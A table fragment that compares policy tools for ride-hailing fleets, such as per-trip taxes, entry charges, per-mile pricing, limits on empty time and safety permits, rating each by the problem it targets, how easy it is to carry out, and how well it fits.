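| Tax per trip | Congestion and revenue | Simple, but riders pay most of it | Still simple, but misses differences in empty miles |
| Entry charge | Congestion in the centre | Mixed results in models | Weak if cars stay in the centre all day |
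| Charge per mile by place and time | Congestion and empty miles | Possible through the app | Best fit, at a reduced rate if other motorists don't pay |
| Limit on empty time | Cruising | Can slow traffic in the centre | Poor fit; parking for idle cars works better |
| Safety permit | Crashes and stalled cars | Covers drivers and vehicles | Necessary, but can keep competitors out |
| Open entry and shared access | Market power | Less urgent, since drivers can use several apps | Good fit, especially in small markets |
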